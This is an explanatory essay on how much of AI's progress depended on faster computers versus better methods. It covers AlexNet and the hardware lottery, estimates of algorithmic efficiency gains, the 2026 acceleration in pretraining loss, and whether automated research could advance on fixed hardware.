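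Boureille's network was small enough for the old machine to train, but he didn't design it there. He first tested the arithmetic in modern software that let him inspect every intermediate value, and he had help from AI tools. The transformer architecture dates from 2017.

Fast computers look least necessary for discovery in the case of the digit recogniser. Karpathy kept five changes to the method. If a researcher in 1989 had tried ten bad ideas for every good one, that would have meant 55 trials of three to twelve days each. One Sun workstation could have finished them in about six months to two years.

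## Did neural networks have to wait for faster chips?

The methods behind LeCun's 1989 digit reader are still the basis of neural networks, but most AI researchers mostly ignored them for more than twenty years. In 2012 a much bigger network of the same kind won an image-recognition contest after five or six days of training on two graphics cards. This is the best historical evidence that AI had to wait for faster computers.

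LeCun had combined two methods. One of them, *backpropagation*, trains a network by working backwards from its mistakes. The program compares the network's output with the right answer and calculates how a small change to each connection in the last layer would affect the error. It uses those results to calculate the same thing for the layer before, and so on back to the first. Then it adjusts every connection slightly and moves on to the next example. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularized the method in 1986 but weren't the first to think of it, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

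LeCun's other method was the *convolutional network*, which applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and convolutional networks to 1982.

### Two graphics cards in a bedroom

Neural networks ran short of computing power from the start. In 1960 Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first ones, complained that as a network gains connections "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive" (quoted in Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, 2020). Computers then became about 50,000 times as fast, by one measure, but in 2009 researchers still found deep networks, those with many layers, too slow for large problems.

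Graphics processors (GPUs) made training neural networks much faster. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications don't depend on one another. An ordinary processor does only a few at a time and spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. A GPU can do thousands at once, because it is built to colour thousands of points on a screen at the same time. Thompson and colleagues report that GPUs at first trained networks 5 to 15 times as fast as ordinary processors, and more than 35 times as fast by 2012. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, they take about ten years to become 35 times as fast.

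Hinton told Mitchell the story of the 2012 contest on the podcast *Machine Learning*. Ilya Sutskever, one of his students at Toronto, was sure that backpropagation would win. Hinton bought another student, Alex Krizhevsky, two Nvidia cards to use in his bedroom, and Krizhevsky wrote exceptionally fast code for them. Their network became known as AlexNet.

The contest supplied 1.2 million training photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and allowed five guesses per test picture. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong on 16.4% of the pictures. Hinton's 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, list the next best entry, from the University of Tokyo, at 26.1%, with teams from Oxford, Amsterdam and two French laboratories slightly behind it. Hinton recalled that two of his most vigorous opponents in computer vision admitted he had been right. Within about a year,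 one of them, Andrew Zisserman, was building better networks than Hinton's group.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. She thinks this held neural networks back for decades. Like Moravec, she points out that general-purpose processors improved so fast that specialised ones soon became obsolete. She adds that most of the special AI computers of the 1980s suited programs that reasoned with logic. A few chips for neural networks followed in the 1990s, but they failed because too few people wanted to buy them. AI students also had to learn Lisp or Prolog, which suited logic but were awkward for writing neural networks.

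Video games then created a mass market for GPUs, chips that happened to be good at multiplying tables of numbers. Hooker calls this a fluke. She notes that a Google network used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats in 2012, and that another network did the same task a year later with two cores and four GPUs.

That comparison shows how much GPUs saved, but also that they weren't strictly necessary, since Google had trained its network by buying enough ordinary processors. Without video games, neural networks might have arrived at about the same time in a few rich companies and some years later everywhere else.

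Hooker worries that the lottery continues, now in favour of neural networks. Her example is the capsule network, a design meant to handle rotated objects better, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built to multiply tables of numbers. She asks how many of today's failures are good ideas that lack the right hardware. There may well be some, but supporters of any failed idea can claim that theirs is one of them, and Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

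### Hinton's list of what went wrong

Hinton has explained the long delay at least twice, in his 2012 course with Srivastava and colleagues, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, and in the 2015 slides.

| | Why backpropagation failed in the 1990s (2012 course) | What was wrong with it in 1986 (2015 slides) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | thousands of times too slow | millions of times too slow |
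| Labelled data | hundreds of times too small | thousands of times too small |
| Starting values of the connections | not sensible | "stupid" |
| Other faults | networks too small | wrong type of unit |

The two lists describe different dates, so the thousandfold difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that Hinton raised his threshold in three years, which would be one way to protect a deferral argument from failure. AlexNet gives a way to check the lists. It takes about 1.4 billion operations to classify a picture and about three times as many to train on one. Krizhevsky ran through the 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times, which comes to roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

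If each operation took one instruction, a 1-MIPS workstation of 1986 would have needed 14,000 years to do what the two GPUs did in less than a week, so it was about a million times too slow. With the roughly 500 MIPS available to AI programs in 1998, the job would have taken 29 years, which is still about 2,000 times too slow. Both of Hinton's estimates are therefore about right for AlexNet, but they don't show how much computing a better-designed network would have needed.

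Support vector machines, a rival method, did slightly better than neural networks on the small datasets of the 1990s, as Hinton recalled in a 2019 interview reposted by VoiceTube. Comparing speech recognition with vision partly tests how much data mattered. The US defence research agency DARPA had paid for large collections of recorded speech to compare systems, while vision had nothing similar before ImageNet. Neural networks beat the best existing systems in speech in 2009 and in vision three years later, although researchers in both fields could buy the same graphics cards. That suggests a lack of data held vision back, but Hinton also thinks speech is the easier problem.

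A bigger dataset would not have helped much without a faster computer. Thompson and colleagues point out that the computing needed for training grows with the number of examples multiplied by the number of connections. If the network has to grow in proportion to the data, ten times the data takes a hundred times the computing. A researcher who had ImageNet in 1990 couldn't have used a workstation to train AlexNet on it.

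Backpropagation passes an error signal back through the layers, multiplying it at each layer by the strength of the connections and the slope of the units' response. In the 1980s, a unit's response usually followed an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is never more than ¼. If the connections have strengths of about 1, seven such layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4⁷, or 16,384, so the first layers learn almost nothing. Researchers made this worse by starting with very weak connections. In his 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said that the signals "tended to die".

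AlexNet used *rectified linear units*, which output *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Their slope is 1 when *x* is positive, so they pass the signal back without shrinking it. They also need less computation than the S-shaped curve, so anyone could have used them in 1986. This part of Hinton's list supports McCarthy, because the obstacle was a missing idea.

But a researcher with a slow computer had little reason to look for that idea. In a network with two layers of S-shaped units, the signal may shrink by a factor of only 16, which hinders training but doesn't prevent it. The problem becomes severe in deep networks, and few people had computers fast enough to train those.

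Hinton's group first got round the problem in the 2000s with *pre-training*, in which each layer in turn learns the patterns in unlabelled data before backpropagation begins. In 2009 a network trained this way misidentified 23.0% of the speech sounds in a standard test, against 24.4% for the best earlier system. In his slides, Hinton calls pre-training a breakthrough but concludes that a deep network can learn without it, and that it mainly helps when labelled data is scarce. Researchers with enough labelled data and computing power could do without pre-training.

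AlexNet also used a new idea called *dropout*, which switches off half the units at random for each training example to keep the network from memorising its examples. Hinton said dropout helped by about one percentage point, while AlexNet won by nearly ten.

Neural networks were unfashionable and neglected. Hinton spent five years as a graduate student in Edinburgh with a supervisor who wanted him to give them up, and he remembers symbolic AI as the only ideology Britain had room for. Even after ImageNet appeared, LeCun couldn't persuade any of his students or postdocs to try winning the contest with a neural network, though he saw that it could be done.

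With more interest in neural networks, researchers might have built AlexNet a few years earlier. Hooker cites work on neural networks with graphics cards from 2004 onwards, and in 2009 Hinton told about a thousand researchers that Nvidia cards would make their programs about 30 times as fast. Neglect is a less convincing explanation for the whole delay, because slow computers partly caused the neglect. Hinton said that while networks worked only on little problems, "you couldn't convince anybody". When LeCun's network read digits, vision researchers told him that this wasn't real vision. Most of them changed their minds quickly once they saw a large network work.

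### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, known for his work on programs that learn by trial and error, thinks the same thing has happened throughout AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that make use of more computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

Sutton argues that researchers build what they know about a task into their programs because computing power hardly changes during a typical research project. This is satisfying and works for a while, but it makes the program complicated and harder to speed up with a bigger computer, so progress levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and somebody with a simpler method and much more computation overtakes them. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing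 power is added.

Machine translation fits his pattern. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google. Och showed that his system kept improving as he trained it on more text, though each further gain of the same size took about twice as much. Other researchers spent the next decade trying to add grammar and meaning, but Google's system remained a lookup table of phrases until neural networks replaced it.

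Within a week, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had overlooked the human work that still goes into neural networks. People designed convolution because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure and label millions of examples. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without human knowledge.

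He is right about AlexNet, which depended on convolution, a labelled dataset and Krizhevsky's programming. His example has since become weaker, because transformers, which don't have convolution built in, have overtaken convolutional networks in much of computer vision. They needed more data and computing, as Sutton would have expected, but people also had to invent them.

Sutton's history is also selective. He describes fields where a general method eventually won, and leaves out general methods that performed poorly however much computing they got. He says the turning point came when computation was available "and a means was found to put it to good use". McCarthy could have agreed, since he thought AI lacked such a means.

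### What the next improvement would cost

Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford this kind of progress, and that chips were improving more slowly. A year later, Thompson and colleagues tried to quantify the problem. They collected 1,058 papers and compared how much computation each network used with how many mistakes it made.

For ImageNet, one of their measures implies that computation rises with the ninth power of performance, so halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much. Another measure gives roughly the fourteenth power, or about 16,000 times as much. They argued from theory that a network of this kind would need at least the fourth power, or 16 times as much, so they thought better methods might help a great deal. Their extrapolation for ImageNet, which allows the network only one guess per picture, was as follows:

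| Error | Training compute | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the best in 2020) | 10²³ FLOP | $1 million |
| 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP | $100 billion |
| 1% | 10³⁷ FLOP | $100 billion billion |

A different curve fitted the same data about equally well and gave a cost of $10 billion billion for reaching 5%. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that progress would stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

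The extrapolation has proved too pessimistic. In 2022 Google's CoCa model reached an error of 9.0%. According to the curve in the table, that should have taken about 30 times as much computing as an error of 11.5%. CoCa trained for about five days on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. NoisyStudent, one of the best systems of 2019, trained for six days on about 1,000 chips, each roughly half as fast. CoCa therefore used only about four times as much computing, though it also relied on better methods and many more pictures. Mistakes in the test itself may put the 5% target out of reach, since Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of its labels are wrong.

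Thompson and colleagues also underestimated how much companies would spend. Today's largest training runs probably use more than a thousand times the compute in the first row, and if they keep growing at the present rate, they will reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. These runs train language models instead of image classifiers, but companies are evidently willing to pay for them. The other half of the forecast was more accurate, since developers have found more efficient methods as well as buying more chips.

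### Could anyone have trained AlexNet in 1993?

A 1990 workstation could not have trained AlexNet in a human lifetime. That doesn't prove that faster computers were necessary, even for recognising photographs, because nobody has shown that every other program would have needed as much computation. Karpathy's rerun of the digit reader suggests that researchers in 1989 could have got more from the machines they had.

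The necessity claim looks even weaker if it covers the best computers of the time. In June 1993, the fastest machine on the first TOP500 list of supercomputers was a CM-5, built by Hillis's company Thinking Machines. It sustained about 60 billion operations a second when solving linear equations, which, like training a network, involves a lot of multiplying tables of numbers. At that speed, it could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in about three months.

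In practice it would probably have taken longer. Messages between processors had badly slowed Moravec's program on an earlier Connection Machine, and Hillis told Web of Stories that people had tried neural networks on his computers but found them "thousands of times too slow to really make it work". ImageNet also didn't exist yet, and no laboratory would have lent its best supercomputer for months to test an unpopular idea. Still, a computer with roughly enough power existed 19 years before AlexNet, though neural network researchers couldn't afford to use one every day.

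The case supports the sufficiency claim less than people often suppose. The graphics cards were on sale for years before AlexNet, but somebody still had to collect the pictures, choose better units and write the code. Translation is a clearer example. By 2007 Google had trained a language model on 2 trillion words and pieces of words, which Saphra and colleagues consider comparable to the amount used for modern models. The model counted short sequences of words, and no amount of extra text would have turned it into a chatbot.

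AlexNet is the best evidence for the shortest-route claim. For more than twenty years after 1986, nobody found a way to recognise ordinary photographs well on a slow computer, though many able people tried other methods. Once researchers had fast chips, they could test deep networks in days and soon learned which of their ideas mattered. A sceptic can object that few people worked on neural networks in the meantime, and that with more effort somebody might have found an efficient method before fast chips arrived. That looks unlikely given how quickly the field improved after 2012.

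In 1995, and until about 2012, "our method is right, but computers are too slow" would have sounded like an excuse. It then turned out to be largely true. Hinton doesn't claim to have foreseen this. He told Mitchell that his group thought in the 1980s that it had solved everything, and didn't realise afterwards that data and computing power were the main problem.

In 1995, a careful observer had some evidence for being patient with neural networks. Networks trained with backpropagation had learned family relationships from 104 examples in 1986 and had learned to read real postal codes from 7,291 examples in 1989, so the method had already worked on increasingly large problems. These results couldn't show how powerful a computer would need to be to handle photographs, but there was more reason for patience than with a method that had never worked at any size.

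## Measuring how much of AI's progress came from better software

Alex Krizhevsky needed about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train AlexNet in 2012. By 2019, a developer could train a network to the same accuracy with 1/44 of the compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published that figure in 2020, and Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT cite it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Better methods had therefore halved the compute needed about every 15 months. Chips that double in speed every two years become only 11 times as fast in seven years, so for this one task software improved faster than hardware.

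### Two ways to separate software from hardware

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to train a network to a fixed level of performance, that of AlexNet. The method is simple, but it covers only that level, and by 2019 few people wanted a network no better than AlexNet.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI did this in 2024 with hundreds of language models. They estimated how much of the improvement came from growth in compute, and credited the rest to better methods. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, and 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that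 extra labour and capital don't explain.

A leftover like this can include effects unrelated to methods. The developers with the best methods also tended to have the most compute, so some of the progress the model attributes to methods may have come from compute. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the total about tenfold. That would leave a 2,200-fold gain, or a doubling every year.

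Most tests also stop being useful within a year or two, because models get nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. In their formula, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, much as a chess player's expected result depends on the gap in ratings. They then assumed that

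capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the value of extra compute and *b* rises as methods improve. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because all the models in a family share the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability a year later can therefore cut the compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

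These figures also give a rough estimate that just over half of the progress came from better methods. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have supplied about 0.3 of that without any increase in compute. The other 0.25 would require training compute to grow 4.5-fold each year, which is close to its actual growth.

These estimates are very uncertain, though. One Llama family implies a fourfold yearly gain from methods and another implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. With compute held fixed, the yearly gain could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so software's share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths.

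All these calculations assume that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute, whether they train on one chip or 100,000. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this assumption.

### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by taking a small modern transformer and replacing its newer parts with older ones, one at a time. The parts they replaced included the formula for each unit's response, the way the network keeps track of word order, and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. After each change, they measured how much compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

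Most of the newer parts saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch to transformers from the older *LSTM* networks, they cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. (An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary.) Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested. Better training data might contribute a factor of 3, better ways of splitting text into tokens 1.6, and *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token, a factor of 2. The total was only about 76-fold. Epoch AI's estimate was 22,000-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

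To look for it, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They put that part at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest, with *C* as the training compute in FLOP:

- LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^−0.067
- Early transformer: 74.9 × *C*^−0.089
- Modern transformer: 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

Ten times the compute removes 14% of an LSTM's avoidable loss and about 19% of either transformer's. The difference compounds with every tenfold increase. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 seem to help about equally at every size.

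A change in how developers divided their compute between network size and training text also mattered more at larger sizes. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra compute mainly for bigger networks. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The mistake wasted little compute in small experiments like those that had led to the advice, but much more in large training runs.

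The curves, extended to 2023 training budgets, imply a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from dividing the compute better. All other improvements multiply this by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total.

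That 88% depends on a very long extrapolation. Their largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the 2023 budget was about 65,000 times as large, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. When they made the difference between the exponents a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two innovations still made up most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers but hardly any on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

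They left improvements in data out of the total because the estimates were so uncertain. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, thinks "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, much of what people call software progress comes from choosing, cleaning and buying better text, rather than from clever programming or faster hardware.

### One invention, measured at four sizes

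The fitted curves show why the measured gain depends on the size of the computer. Each row of this table is based on how much compute an LSTM would need to reach the same loss as an early transformer trained with the compute in the first column.

| Transformer's training compute | LSTM's training compute | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 14 times |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 62 times |
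| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 280 times |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 times |

No new methods are invented between one row and the next. A university laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP gets a 14-fold gain from switching to transformers and no further gain after that. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year moves down a row about every three years, and each time it can report another 4.5-fold gain in the efficiency of its methods. It would find no progress in methods if it compared its new models with older transformers instead of LSTMs.

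Suppose a developer goes from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. An LSTM would need 1.3 billion times the original computation to match that transformer, so the total improvement is 1.3-billion-fold. If the new computer comes first, hardware contributes a factor of a million and the transformer then contributes 1,300. If the transformer comes first, it contributes a factor of 14 and the computer then contributes 93 million. On a logarithmic scale, software's share is a third in the first order and an eighth in the second. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer here to how much of the improvement came from software. The gain from better software depends on the computing power available, which is also why a new SAT solver added far more on a 2019 computer than on a 1999 one.

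Extended to smaller amounts of compute, the curves cross at about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, and below that the LSTM is better. A PDP-10 doing one operation per microsecond would have taken about 40 days to do that much arithmetic. If the curves hold so far below the sizes anyone measured, a researcher in 1976 who had somehow thought of both networks would have used more than a month of computer time on each and concluded that the transformer was no improvement. Karpathy found something similar when he replaced LeCun's digit reader with a tiny transformer.

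This supports Moravec's argument that fast computers help people find good methods. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may make small networks worse and large ones better, and a researcher with only a small computer would reject those methods. The crossing curves are much weaker evidence for the necessity claim, which covers every possible program.

The next table collects the estimates. The last column uses the formula for the wait from the beginning of the report, assuming chips double in speed every two years. The two estimates that cover every stage of development, including the training after a model's first stage, come from Cunningham and colleagues.

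| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait for a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 1.3 times | 22 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, matching AlexNet | 1.7 times | 16 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 2.1 times | 13 years |
| Epoch AI, language models, 2024 | about 3 times | 10 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages, 2025 | 3.5 times | 9 years |
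| Ho and colleagues, many tests, 2025 | 6 times | 6 years |
| Ho, all stages, 2026 | 10 times | 5 years |

Anyone who turns a compute threshold into a date, as Cotra did, has to choose one of these rates. The choice also depends on the size of the training runs a developer can do. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from chips that double in speed every two years. For the largest runs, methods improved far more than chips.

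### Cheaper answers and the same laptop

Better methods also make finished models cheaper to use. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

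Earlier estimates varied widely depending on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold on two mathematics tests, and a study that found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance.

Prices are a poor measure of software progress because they also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept less profit. Subtracting the contribution of chips is difficult too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The first measure includes memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. Someone who counted only arithmetic would wrongly credit software with the difference, which came from hardware.

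Running models on a laptop is a simpler test, because the owner can keep the hardware the same. In March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison ran two of Meta's first Llama models on a laptop. Meta claimed that the larger one was competitive with GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. In August 2025 he ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at about 82 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip and 64 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI says this model does about as well on common tests as its o3-mini, released in January 2025. Apple had sold such laptops since early 2023, so for more than two years their owners had a powerful enough computer and lacked only the program, which is what McCarthy said about the PDP-10.

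Small models have improved further since then. In April 2026 Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter model that, according to the company, beat its previous 397-billion-parameter model on every major coding test. Willison ran a compressed copy on a newer laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, but the copy takes only 17 gigabytes and would have fitted on his old one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading models.

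Part of this gain comes from doing more calculation per answer. In an old experiment, GPT-4o had to add numbers of up to 13 digits and write the answer in words. Willison repeated it with a small model, a later one in the same Alibaba series. The model got 24% of the sums right when it had to answer immediately. When it could work through the steps first, it got 167 out of 169 right, but took much longer on each.

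Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, in which case some of the computation behind its ability isn't counted in its own training compute. Ho and colleagues therefore left models trained this way out of their estimate. Like the experiments on vintage computers, the laptops are evidence about the compute needed to run a model, not to train it.

### The sudden improvement of 2026

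In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss on its own code of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the results gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that shared safety measures were more urgent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

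If methods stay the same and compute grows steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly as it approaches its unavoidable minimum. Something must have changed, but a graph of loss against release dates can't show whether it was the methods or a sudden jump in compute. Telling these apart requires knowing how much compute went into each model. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes thought a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research came from using compute more efficiently.

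gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. By this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and scaled up quickly because it already had the chips. If so, the sudden fall combined a delayed gain from software with a delayed gain from hardware, and the rate since February says little about how fast either will improve in future.

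Loss also doesn't capture a growing part of AI's progress. Kaplan (2026), the Kaplan behind the 2020 advice and now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

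Those look like scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the Rosetta Stone measure. On that index, a 30-fold increase in training compute usually adds about 22 points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, in work Gundlach and colleagues cite, that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. It also noted that such models cost much more to run.

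Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that explanation. OpenAI's models had also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's change came in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning later. METR had seen internal data that outsiders haven't, but the public record fits either explanation. Both give software a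 large part of the credit. They differ over whether the speed-up was a single step or the start of something that will continue.

### What researchers think slower hardware would have cost

In surveys in 2016 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much less progress AI would have made if the cost of computing had fallen only about half as far over the previous decade, on a logarithmic scale. They asked similar questions about researchers' effort, funding, training data and algorithms. In 2023 respondents thought that the smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress more than halving researchers' effort would have.

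It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Respondents had to imagine a history that didn't happen, and the inputs overlap, because researchers with less compute would also have found and used fewer methods that depend on scale. Developers could also have made up much of the difference by spending more. If computing costs had fallen 5-fold in a decade instead of 20-fold, each dollar would buy a quarter as much compute. But training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, mostly because developers spend more, so at that pace a fourfold shortage would put a developer only about a year behind.

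### Could automated research advance on fixed hardware?

Suppose that AI systems take over AI research and nobody builds any more chips. The shortage of hardware will hardly slow the systems if they can keep finding better methods, but progress will soon stop if each new method needs larger experiments to test it.

Researchers already use far more compute to find methods than to apply them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training of its models. The rest went into experiments and other work that never directly became part of a product.

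How much extra researchers speed up progress depends on how easily thought can replace experiment. Suppose a company suddenly had 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, the extra researchers would have to wait and progress wouldn't speed up at all. If researchers can partly make up for the shortage of experiments by choosing better ones, the rate of progress might grow with, say, the cube root of their number, making it 4.6 times as fast.

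Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. Their results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether useful experiments must get bigger as the largest models do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could answer more of the question by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers what they could do with twice the staff or twice the compute.

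They also calculated how useful AI would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in chips or human staff. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises capability by about 0.065 points on the Epoch index. Recent history suggests that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. For each efficiency gain to lead to another at least as large, those 0.065 points must add at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% for each point on the index.

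The best available figure is lower, at about 9% per point. It comes from engineers at Anthropic, who reported that AI made them four times as productive after models had gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think this is still very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points would be only 4.4% per point. But the figure seems to be rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

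Rapid early gains in efficiency could still slow down. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI agents make one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so training as a whole is less than twice as efficient. METR saw a similar slowdown when agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human researchers kept finding more.

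Agents have had successes on fixed hardware too. In March 2026 Dan Woods wanted to run Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter model on a MacBook with 48 gigabytes of memory, but the model took up 120 gigabytes even when compressed. According to Willison, Woods had Claude run 90 experiments and write a program that fetched from disk only the parts of the network that each token needed. The model then produced more than five tokens a second, but that version had lost the ability to use other software. A less compressed version worked properly and produced 4.4 tokens a second. The experiments were easy to run and had an obvious measure of success, so this is weak evidence about harder research.

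Gundlach's results seem to favour the pessimists, because the biggest improvements benefited only people who kept buying compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, an automated researcher could keep discovering better algorithms, but they wouldn't raise capability without more training compute.

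They also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit growing computers because their computers were growing. A company that expects ten times the compute in two years has little reason to look for tricks that help only small training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people and AI systems would look for different methods, and the past decade is a poor guide to what they would find.

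One long record of progress at a fixed level of performance supports this reply. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year, on a model that was tiny by 2026 standards. But the people who made those improvements could borrow ideas that others had tested on much larger computers, and automated researchers confined to old hardware would get no new ideas from such tests.

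## Forecasts that date AI by the arrival of enough computing power

A forecaster who states how much computing power AI needs and how fast computers improve can calculate a date for AI, and others can check it once the date has passed. They need to score the hardware and AI predictions separately, because the hardware may arrive on time without AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) note in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, can date only the hardware. The claim that this much hardware will lead to AI is still the forecaster's opinion.

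### Moravec's four dates

In his 2004 account, Moravec went through his own forecasts of human-level robots in order.

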